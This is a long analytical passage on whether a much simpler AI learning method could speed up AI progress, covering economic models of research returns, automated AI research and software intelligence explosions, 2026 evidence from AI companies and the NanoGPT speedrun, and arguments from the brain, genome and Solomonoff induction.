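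No row in the table shows a clear saving of training compute, so these changes would have added little to measured software progress at first, even where they transformed a field. They most often saved human work, such as labelling steps or maintaining half a million lines of code.

Most of these simple methods needed large amounts of compute to succeed, and the ideas behind them were often much older. For example, Silver and colleagues describe two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned by playing against themselves but reached only a weak amateur level. They lacked AlphaGo Zero's deep networks and its use of search during training, and the hardware of their time could not have run its 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. The LSTM dates from 1997, nearly two decades before Google used it to replace the translation pipeline. R1-Zero's training loop can be explained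 in four steps, but it worked far better on a base model that had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

Among these cases, the simplifications that worked across many tasks, or took over a product used by millions of people, all came from companies with thousands of chips. A single researcher could train the Tiny Recursive Model on a handful of GPUs, but it is the narrowest of the methods.

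## How could a simpler method speed up later progress?

The simplifications in Go, translation and reasoning saved little or no training compute when they first appeared, so a simpler method would have to speed up later progress mostly by making research easier. This could happen in several ways, and a standard economic model of research shows which would produce a single jump and which a lasting increase in pace.

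### What simplicity could do for research

A training recipe with ten adjustable parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interact, while a recipe with four has only six. Ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed that the parts of a language model are suited to each other, so changing one often means retuning others. With fewer parts, a researcher needs fewer runs to test an idea and can more easily tell why it worked.

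When fields share a method, an improvement made in one can also help the others. Suppose five fields of equal size each use their own method, and then all switch to the same one. Up to five times as many people are now working on each field's method. Residual networks, for example, spread from image recognition to Go. But this increase happens only once, and the gain is smaller if the fields' researchers would have found the same improvements anyway.

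More people can contribute to a short program. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. But paying for a large run to check whether an idea still works at scale is harder than reading the program.

Chip designers can specialise more when most developers run the same few operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by Steven Byrnes says that graphics chips have probably become better suited to Transformers since 2019, in ways not fully reflected in their advertised speed. Getting existing chips to run at full capacity would give only another 2–3× speedup. Specialised chips also favour the current method, so a simpler rival would have to start on hardware built for a different one.

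A method that made experiments need less compute could speed up research a lot, even if developers kept their final training runs as large as before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. Research could also speed up if small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute.

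Finally, a new method can learn something that people used to set by hand, as AlphaGo Zero did with AlphaGo's input features. That choice then improves with more data and compute, and researchers can work on something else. This would keep speeding up progress only if each new method learned the choices that people were adjusting in the last one. Automated search doesn't always achieve this. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls that AutoML, which searched automatically for better architectures and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

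### A model of research

Let S be the efficiency of the best methods and R the amount of research effort. The standard model, which Cunningham and colleagues trace to the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β).

The constant θ measures how productive research is overall. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth that the same effort produces.

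The returns to research are r = λ/β. If research effort R grows at a steady rate, efficiency S can grow steadily only when the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β). This happens when S grows r times as fast as R, measured in logarithms. With r = 1, tripling research effort every year triples efficiency every year.

We can see what a simplification might do by starting from that case, where λ, β and S all equal 1, and either tripling θ or halving β.

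| Years after the change | S with no change | S with θ tripled | S with β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 27 | 79 | 196 |
| 4 | 81 | 241 | 1,681 |

Tripling θ speeds up progress temporarily, with efficiency rising 7× in the first year, 3.6× in the second and 3.2× in the third before growth settles back towards 3× a year. S still ends up three times higher than it would have been, which puts the field permanently one year ahead. The general formula for this gain is 3^(1/β), so with β = 2, tripling θ would leave S only 1.7 times higher.

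Halving β has less effect at first but doubles r, so growth rises gradually from 3× to 9× a year even though research effort grows no faster. After two years, S is 25 in both cases. Someone who measured only S then could not tell a temporary burst from a permanent change of pace, though the yearly growth rates would already differ.

### A higher level or a faster pace?

Most of the benefits of simplicity resemble a rise in θ. Fewer parts make each experiment more informative, and merging fields makes each discovery more useful, but each change gives most of its benefit only once. A wave of new contributors raises R, which also gives a mostly one-time benefit unless the number of contributors keeps growing faster than before.

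β would fall only if later improvements became harder more slowly than they used to. This could happen if late improvements are hard mainly because of complexity, since a simple method would remove much of it. But researchers soon start adding parts again, as they did between AlphaZero and MuZero, and there is no obvious reason the next round of additions would be easier than the last. Learned choices seem more likely to lower β, because further progress on them depends less on new human ideas.

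The Transformer is the best-documented large change, and it fits neither case well. Its advantage grew as training runs got larger, while later refinements added fairly little. This looks like a gain in level that increased with compute, and it doesn't suggest that the Transformer sped up later discoveries. It seems reasonable to expect the same of another simplification, and to assume a lower β only with separate evidence.

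Even the gain in level can be disappointing if the simplification affects only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If each takes half the compute and a new method makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost only halves. Progress then depends almost entirely on the process that the new method didn't improve. They call the result a "growth spurt".

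### When AI systems do the research

In the model so far, people supply the research effort. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Growth then depends on S^(λ−β) and speeds up as S rises if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary program that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months, although physical limits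 would stop them first.

For a more realistic case, they suppose that efficiency is already doubling every month when AI systems take over. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still improves by about 30× in just under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes under five days. So r matters a great deal in the long run, but efficiency can still improve very quickly for a year when r is below 1.

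A simplification that tripled θ would make everything happen sooner, and the eight months in the paper-writing example would shrink to under three. This could produce a dramatic burst of progress, but it would not turn a slowing process into self-sustaining acceleration, because the condition for that, r > 1, does not include θ.

The step from S to R is also less certain than it looks, because the number of AI researchers that fit on the chips depends on how efficiently finished models run, while most of the measurements are of how efficiently developers train them. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates. They also point out that developers can use more efficient training to make more capable models, which should be worth more than extra copies.

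Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated AI taking over AI research with constant compute. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as its recent pace, and might be more than 10 times as fast. The simulations did not support a pace 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. A much simpler and more efficient method could be such a shift.

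### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in logic | 3.5 |
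| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The computer vision figure measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in their ability and available compute.

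Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. They allow up to a doubling of r for improvements beyond training efficiency, such as better prompting and running models faster, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities. This gives a best guess of about 1–4, which they cut to about 0.5–2 if the amount of hardware is fixed. The adjustments are as large as the differences between fields and rest mostly on judgement, so the data alone can't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

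In February 2026, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter also described existing estimates of r as falling on both sides of 1. It argued that they rely on software progress of 3× a year, and that using 10× should raise r several-fold. The effect is probably smaller. On a steady growth path, r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly effort factor. If research effort triples each year, 3× progress gives r = 1 and 10× progress gives r = 2.1, about double. The 1.5× a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small-scale pre-training gives r = 0.37. Uncertainty about the measured pace is therefore enough to move r from well below 1 to well above it.

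### Would progress continue without larger training runs?

These calculations attribute all the growth in efficiency to research effort. But if much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs, more researchers alone could not have produced it, and the estimates of r are too high. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes this as a serious flaw in essentially all the earlier work. Forethought's comparison of a 21,400× gain with rising compute and a 155× gain at a fixed scale suggests how large the error might be. The logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400, so using the fixed-scale gain would reduce r by about half. Since nearly all of the 155× came from one invention, even this lower value may not describe ordinary research.

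Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T rises too. If progress works this way, automated researchers could discover excellent methods and have no way to use them.

Josephson came to a similar view after surveying improvements to language models. He estimates that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain came from changes that needed a lot of compute to show their value. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, seemed of little use when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments,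 and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer of the world's experiments are now close to the frontier in size. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that no academic group could have seen a few years ago. Both seem right, which suggests that fixed compute would still allow many useful experiments, at least until the best ideas required larger ones.

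Eth and Davidson offer several other replies:

- More efficient methods make experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year.
- Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and choose more informative tests.
- Research could move towards prompting and short fine-tuning runs, which use little compute.
- Shorter training could reduce the delay between generations. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could make each run three times shorter and still use ten times the effective compute.

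Much depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

A deeper reply is that researchers developed methods for large scales because compute was growing, and that they might have looked for and found different methods if it had stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use the economists' term "directed technical change" for this. The point about incentives is fair, but academic groups have worked with little compute for years, and the simplifications that spread most widely still came from companies with a lot of it.

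The objection also applies less to data. The Epoch AI essay notes that automated researchers might make fast progress by building better practice problems for models, without larger training runs. Its writer came to think that a software-driven explosion was less likely than he had believed, but he still saw about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

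AI companies now use their own models heavily in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from copying short snippets out of chatbots in 2023–2025 to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from this period:

- Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4–2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's researchers reported a factor of about 4.
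- Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly 8× between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In a comparison of research decisions, an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

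A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. These figures show rapidly growing use, but they are much weaker evidence of additional discoveries, because spending is an input and more lines of code don't necessarily mean more progress. People can also misjudge their own productivity, as in a well-known 2025 experiment where AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

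Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

1. The returns to research, which they take to be 1, because they assume that both efficiency and research effort triple each year.
2. The increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which is unknown.
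3. The increase in ECI from better algorithms, about 6.5 points each time effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The product has to exceed 1, so each ECI point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Those seven points have to roughly triple research effort, because with r = 1, tripling efficiency again takes three times the effort.

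For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If research productivity has risen 4× since then, it has grown by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think 4× is very likely an overestimate. They also think total research output rises by less than labour productivity, because research needs compute too. They expect the figure to be rising.

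The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold depends on r. If software progress is 10× a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. If progress at fixed scale is only 1.5× a year, the threshold is over 40%. In a METR research note (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for settling the question.

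Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities that help with AI research from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Models could become excellent at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Faster gains in measured efficiency might then have little effect outside AI research.

### Automated search on a small training program

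The NanoGPT speedrun is a more direct test, because contestants have to reach a fixed loss and there is a record of what people have achieved. METR (2026) describes the task as a small version of real pre-training research. By April 2026, four recent records were credited to AI agents.

METR (2026) then compared the costs of human and automated work on the speedrun. It estimated that each 1% improvement by humans cost very roughly $2,500, or about 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of past effort. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

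Six AI models started from a highly optimised March 2026 version of the program, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found some improvements cheaply but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on people kept bringing gains. The published curve for agents comes from a single run, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence about what agents can do now.

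*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit on the low branches, but adding more robots doesn't help once those branches are bare. A mature program has few easy improvements left, and the agents in METR's test started from one that people had already improved dozens of times. A new, simpler method would have many easy improvements left, so agents that now add little to mature methods might be very useful in the first months after it appears.

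### Complexity and other brakes

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that science has a "complexity brake": the better researchers understand intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert quotes a version that also uses patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900, as evidence. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since one may cover a minor gadget and another a new industry. More importantly, the model already includes a brake of this kind whenever β is above zero. The brake prevents a self-sustaining acceleration only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice the research effort of the last, and Allen's argument gives no reason to expect a brake that strong.

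One informal plot of performance against lines of code suggests that later gains have been smaller and have taken more code. We would expect this pattern if complexity slows a project down, but both the pattern and the slowdown are compatible with values of r above or below 1. If a field has accumulated a lot of code for small gains, a short replacement would make the next changes easier, at least for a while.

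Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to research but friction keeps progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He gives three main reasons. First, agents are good at improving a single number, but the best researchers balance many goals at once, and he thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Second, adding more agents has diminishing returns, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Third, people will still decide who gets expensive compute.

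To illustrate the diminishing returns, Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose agents make 80% of research a hundred times faster and leave the rest unchanged. The whole then goes only 4.8 times faster, and no improvement in the agents could make it more than five times faster. Lambert observes that a researcher can benefit from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day.

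This is convincing as long as people direct the agents and the fraction p stays fixed, but less so if agents learn to choose the tasks, which would raise p. The comparison of research decisions suggests that they are getting better at this. Lambert doubts that better optimisation will lead to new paradigms, and the speedrun results give his view some support. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that dividing work among millions of AI researchers and combining the results could limit progress even with full automation. In the model, that would mean a low λ. A method with few interacting parts might also ease this limit if it let more people or agents work without interfering with one another.

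### How soon does a new method approach its ceiling?

The effect of a new method also depends on how much room for improvement the first good version leaves. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One, which he loosely associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people very quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with the available data and hardware. The other expects a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient.

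In 2018, Christiano imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 all the non-AI technology of 2017, including its software tools, hardware and data. He thought it plausible that 20 of them could nearly match the best machine learning of 2017 within three years, or 60 person-years of work. Byrnes agrees with the general idea but makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which he thinks can be hard to discover.

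As evidence, Byrnes cites the modest gains in core learning algorithms since the Transformer. He argues that the two-year delay before the Chinchilla correction doesn't count against him, because researchers found the mistake fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter.

The speedrun partly supports both schools. A 33× improvement is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, that is some 5,600 hours, or about three person-years, and probably less because early gains tend to be easier. The starting program was therefore a long way from its ceiling, as the long-tail view predicts, but it took very little labour to get much closer. The contestants could borrow ideas from the whole field, however, and they measure time on particular chips. Much of the gain came from hardware tuning, which has firm limits. (One 9% improvement came from installing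 a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library.)

A commenter on Byrnes's essay looked at how quickly the speedrun's gains were shrinking. Early on, training time fell with the number of records raised to the power of 0.80. After about the twelfth record, the exponent was 0.53. If every record had taken the same effort, these exponents would be estimates of r, and both are below 1. Records vary a lot in difficulty, so this is only suggestive, but it shows that improvement continued at a slower rate, without a sudden stop.

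If a new method approached its ceiling quickly, most of its benefit would come within a short period. Christiano's 60 person-years of work would take 10,000 equally capable AI researchers about two days if it could be divided evenly, but it couldn't be, and experiments take time. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that needs little training data and compute, which would speed up experiments and shorten the period further. If the long-tail view is right, the first version of a simpler method might be worse than the complicated one it eventually replaces, and people could easily dismiss it, as they could have dismissed neural translation in 2014.

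## Is there a much simpler method still to be found?

Nobody has built a general learning method that is far simpler than today's and works as well, so the evidence that one exists is indirect. The main evidence is the human brain, which learns languages, trades and sciences without trillions of words of text. But the arguments support different senses of "simpler", and a learning procedure with a short description may still need a lot of data or compute.

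### What Byrnes predicts

Steven Byrnes makes the most specific forecast, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that a different algorithm, similar to the brain's, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). His standard for AGI is demanding. For example, a system should be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He predicts that:

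- language models will never reach superintelligence (working things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field), whatever training or tools developers add
- a brain-like system with human-level ability and speed will need about one gaming GPU, even to train from random weights
- its training will take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022
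- once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take only 0–30 more person-years of research and at most about two years
- all this will probably happen 5 to 25 years from 2025, though he says nobody really knows.

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 1,000 times less is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at full speed could do that in about three weeks, close to the "couple weeks" Byrnes expects on such hardware. A gaming GPU, at roughly 10^14 operations a second, would need about six years. Byrnes suggests "many months" for a single GPU, so that prediction implies even less compute. He says the compute figures come largely from his views on what the brain computes, but he doesn't argue for them in the essay, or for the ceiling on language models.

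A commenter who replied to the prediction about research effort expects weaker versions of any new method to come first. Developers would run these on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, even though it took many years of research to develop.

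Byrnes expects a sudden jump because a brain-like system, like AlphaZero, would start from nothing. Most of the work would go into reaching human level, and little more would take it far beyond. But the commenter estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one. Byrnes also asks what bottleneck could allow impressive results and still delay superintelligence by hundreds of person-years of work. The commenter suggests efficiency, since early versions might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime. The commenter's account fits the earlier cases better. Neural translation was competitive two years before it was clearly ahead, and AlphaGo went through several versions before it stopped relying on human knowledge.

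### How much information is in the genome?

The genome has to describe how to build a brain, so its size limits how long the description of the brain's learning procedure can be. Michael Nielsen estimates the relevant part in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs.
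2. Each base pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference is 250 million bits.
3. Suppose that half of this concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits.
4. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.

A description of the brain's wiring would be much longer. Using ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, Nielsen gets about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times more. The genome is too short to list the connections, so it must contain a plan for a brain that forms most of them through growth and experience.

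However, the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't give a strict limit, because it covers only the differences between chimpanzee and human brains, and chimpanzees are already good learners. Nielsen acknowledges this and guesses that the most interesting principles lie in what is unique to humans. Without that guess, the limit is the whole genome, about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), an unknown part of which concerns learning.

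DNA does nothing without a cell to read it and a body to grow in. This probably doesn't change the estimate much, because the genome also encodes most of the cell's machinery, and what a child learns from its surroundings counts as training data.

A more serious problem is that both figures are large for machine learning. Even 125 million bits is about 16 megabytes, while a few hundred lines of code using standard libraries can train a language model. The genome argument rules out the idea that a learner as capable as a person needs an astronomically long description. But it can't establish that the brain's method is simpler than a Transformer, and the commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks the brain looks far more complicated.

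Byrnes has a better argument for generality. People all have essentially the same brain design, and they invented farming, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared them for rocket engineering, so their learning procedure must rely on assumptions broad enough to fit almost anything, such as that patterns recur and that things have parts. A procedure that relies only on such assumptions could be quite short but still hard to discover.

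### Is the cortex one repeated circuit?

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. If the same circuit learns to see, speak and plan, a researcher who understood one unit would understand much of what makes people intelligent.

Some evidence for a common learning rule comes from ferrets. In an experiment reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed columns of cells that responded to particular directions, laid out in a map like the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could use this region to tell apart lights from different directions. As Nielsen points out, the tests covered only very crude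 vision, so they give the idea limited support.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought instead that intelligence came from the diversity of the brain's parts and not from any single principle. He based this on the brain's anatomy, which has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which do recognisably different jobs. Nielsen cites related evidence that people everywhere share complex behaviours, such as music and the use of pronouns, and that many behaviours depend on the same brain areas in everyone. He replies that common principles could still produce these differences, as gravity produces the different motions of comets and planets.

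That reply only shows that uniformity is possible. A circuit can repeat 100 million times and still be complicated. Byrnes says the dozens of theories of what the layers do contradict one another, and that simulations based on them are toys. He also notes that the cortex works with other structures, including the thalamus and basal ganglia. Innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity also affect what people learn, and a copy of the cortical circuit alone would lack them. Uniformity is therefore a reason to look for one shared learning rule, but we can infer little from it about how long that rule is.

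### How much less data do people need?

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. Frank (2023) notes that language models seem to pick up new tasks from a few examples only after training on enormous amounts of text, while children can do so with far less language than even the smallest of these models.

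One explanation is that evolution did most of the training. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals rely mainly on innate structure, and that their learning is no better than machine learning. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold trained weights, which take up terabytes in a leading model. But the genome could still encode a good starting structure in compressed form, as Zador thinks it does. Patel adds that educated people can learn a new programming language without many teachers, while even fully pre-trained models need many expert examples for each new skill.

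*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) makes the most detailed case that no unknown method is needed. It points out that a model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once, which weakens Patel's claim about new skills. But the model can do this only while the instructions are in its context, so a lasting skill may still need a lot of training.

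The essay also points to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent years learning how objects move. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. Players took over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders and platforms were unrecognizable. Prior knowledge clearly saves a lot of practice. But most of that knowledge comes from childhood, so we still need to explain how children acquire it from limited experience.

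Children do receive a lot of data through their senses. The essay estimates that each eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Allowing for overlap between the eyes, that is about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in the largest open text collections. Patel and Byrnes reply that people born blind are as intelligent as everyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. This seems to rule out the amount of visual data as the explanation. However, blind and deafblind people still explore the world by touch and choose what to explore next, which a model reading a fixed collection of text cannot do.

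Another possibility is that the brain needs less data because it is so large, with 100 to 150 trillion connections. But in the loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, size can help only so much. The equation adds one term that shrinks with model size N, as N^(−0.34), to another that shrinks with the amount of training text D, as D^(−0.28), and a larger model reduces only the first.

At the best balance for a given compute budget, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The same loss would then require 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel puts the limit at about ten. The equation may not hold for models so much larger than those used to fit it, but size alone would have to reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands to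 close the gap.

Some existing methods use data very efficiently. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, learns a model of an Atari game, plans with it, and keeps learning from old experience. After about two hours of play, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. It failed badly in others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people. Its efficiency comes from doing much more computation for each moment of play. In a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), models wrote new documents based on pairs of related documents in their training text. Training on these new documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have given, but it also required extra computation.

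*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that most ways to close the gap need more compute, and that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more than the best gaming GPU could supply. Byrnes replied in the comments that imagined practice shouldn't count as explaining human efficiency, because people who replay a chess game in their heads give up learning from their surroundings while they do it. He proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general method gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and games, then 30 hours of driving. He says no known method would then drive as well as a person. The essay's author accepts that some ideas are missing, but gives about a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with around two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary additions, could match a human driver.

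The gap is good evidence that better ways to use data exist, but weaker evidence that they would also save compute. Byrnes says data efficiency is not his main reason for expecting low compute requirements.

Current methods look especially wasteful in reinforcement learning on long problems. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right, it gains at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives this rate as a rough upper limit for the longest reasoning. One bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about the next word, so we can't infer from this calculation how much faster learning could be. But feedback on why an attempt failed, which people often get, would clearly help.

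### Short laws and the doubt about general intelligence

Nielsen also argues from the history of science that apparent complexity is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence. In the sixteenth century, almost nobody could have expected one law to explain the motions of planets, comets and the tides, as Newton's law of gravity later did. Quantum mechanics gave a short explanation of the periodic table, and natural selection explained the diversity of species.

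Nielsen's examples are all successes, though, and he doesn't count the fields where nobody has found a short law. A short explanation may also be of little use to an engineer. Natural selection, one of his examples, takes a few sentences to state, but nobody could design an eye from them. Nielsen is sympathetic to the idea of a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because optimistic researchers try more things, but he doubts that anyone will ever implement intelligence in a program of up to 1,000 lines.

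Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, doubts that intelligence is a single general ability. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he defines it as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. An excellent driving system, for example, need not be a good babysitter. He therefore expects better and better gadgets rather than a "wonder algorithm".

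The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that a simulated Einstein running 1,000 times faster would clearly be superintelligent, whether or not anyone can define the word. Pinker answers that Einstein was brilliant in only some fields, and that a faster mind would still have to wait for experiments. Both points seem right, but they are about minds that already exist rather than the methods that produce them. A single learning procedure could train separate models to drive, babysit and do physics, as AlphaZero's procedure did for chess, shogi and Go.

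Language models go further, since one trained model can translate, write software and solve competition mathematics. In 2022 Pinker observed that hardly anyone used GPT-3 to answer email or draft a legal brief, which he said was because it had no way to represent intentions. GPT-3's successors do both using much the same core method. This is strong evidence against the practical side of his argument, though he is right that no learner can be best in every conceivable environment.

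### A short program can be impossible to run

Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction from the 1960s, is the extreme case of a method that is simple to describe and needs very little data. It predicts a sequence of bits as follows:

1. Consider every possible program.
2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far.
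4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

Suppose a program of K bits produced the data. It starts with weight 2^(−K) and is never ruled out, so the method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). The total surprise, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is then at most K bits, however long the sequence is. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability below 1/2, the total surprise grows by at least one bit. If K is 1,000, this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in a sequence of a billion bits.

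The method is impossible to run exactly, because some programs continue forever without producing another bit and no general procedure can identify them all. Even a cut-down version is impractical. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of exactly 100 bits, which is about as much information as 12 typed characters. Running each for 1,000 steps would take over 10^33 operations, about 60 million times GPT-4's training compute. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* had the impression that the known approximations also need enormous amounts of compute, unless "approximation" is used very loosely.

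Much of the complexity in practical methods therefore serves to make them faster. Gradient-based training avoids the search over programs by improving a single network step by step. It is not guaranteed to find the best explanation, but it can run on real hardware.

The brain shows, as Solomonoff induction can't, that a capable learner can fit in a small physical device. But brain activity is hard to convert into FLOP. A 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. If all that detail matters, the brain does far more computation than a simple count of its connections suggests. Byrnes thinks most of it doesn't matter. He compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to model physically but only has to switch on and off. His gaming-GPU prediction depends heavily on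 this comparison, which nobody can test properly until someone knows what the cortex computes.

### Could people find it?

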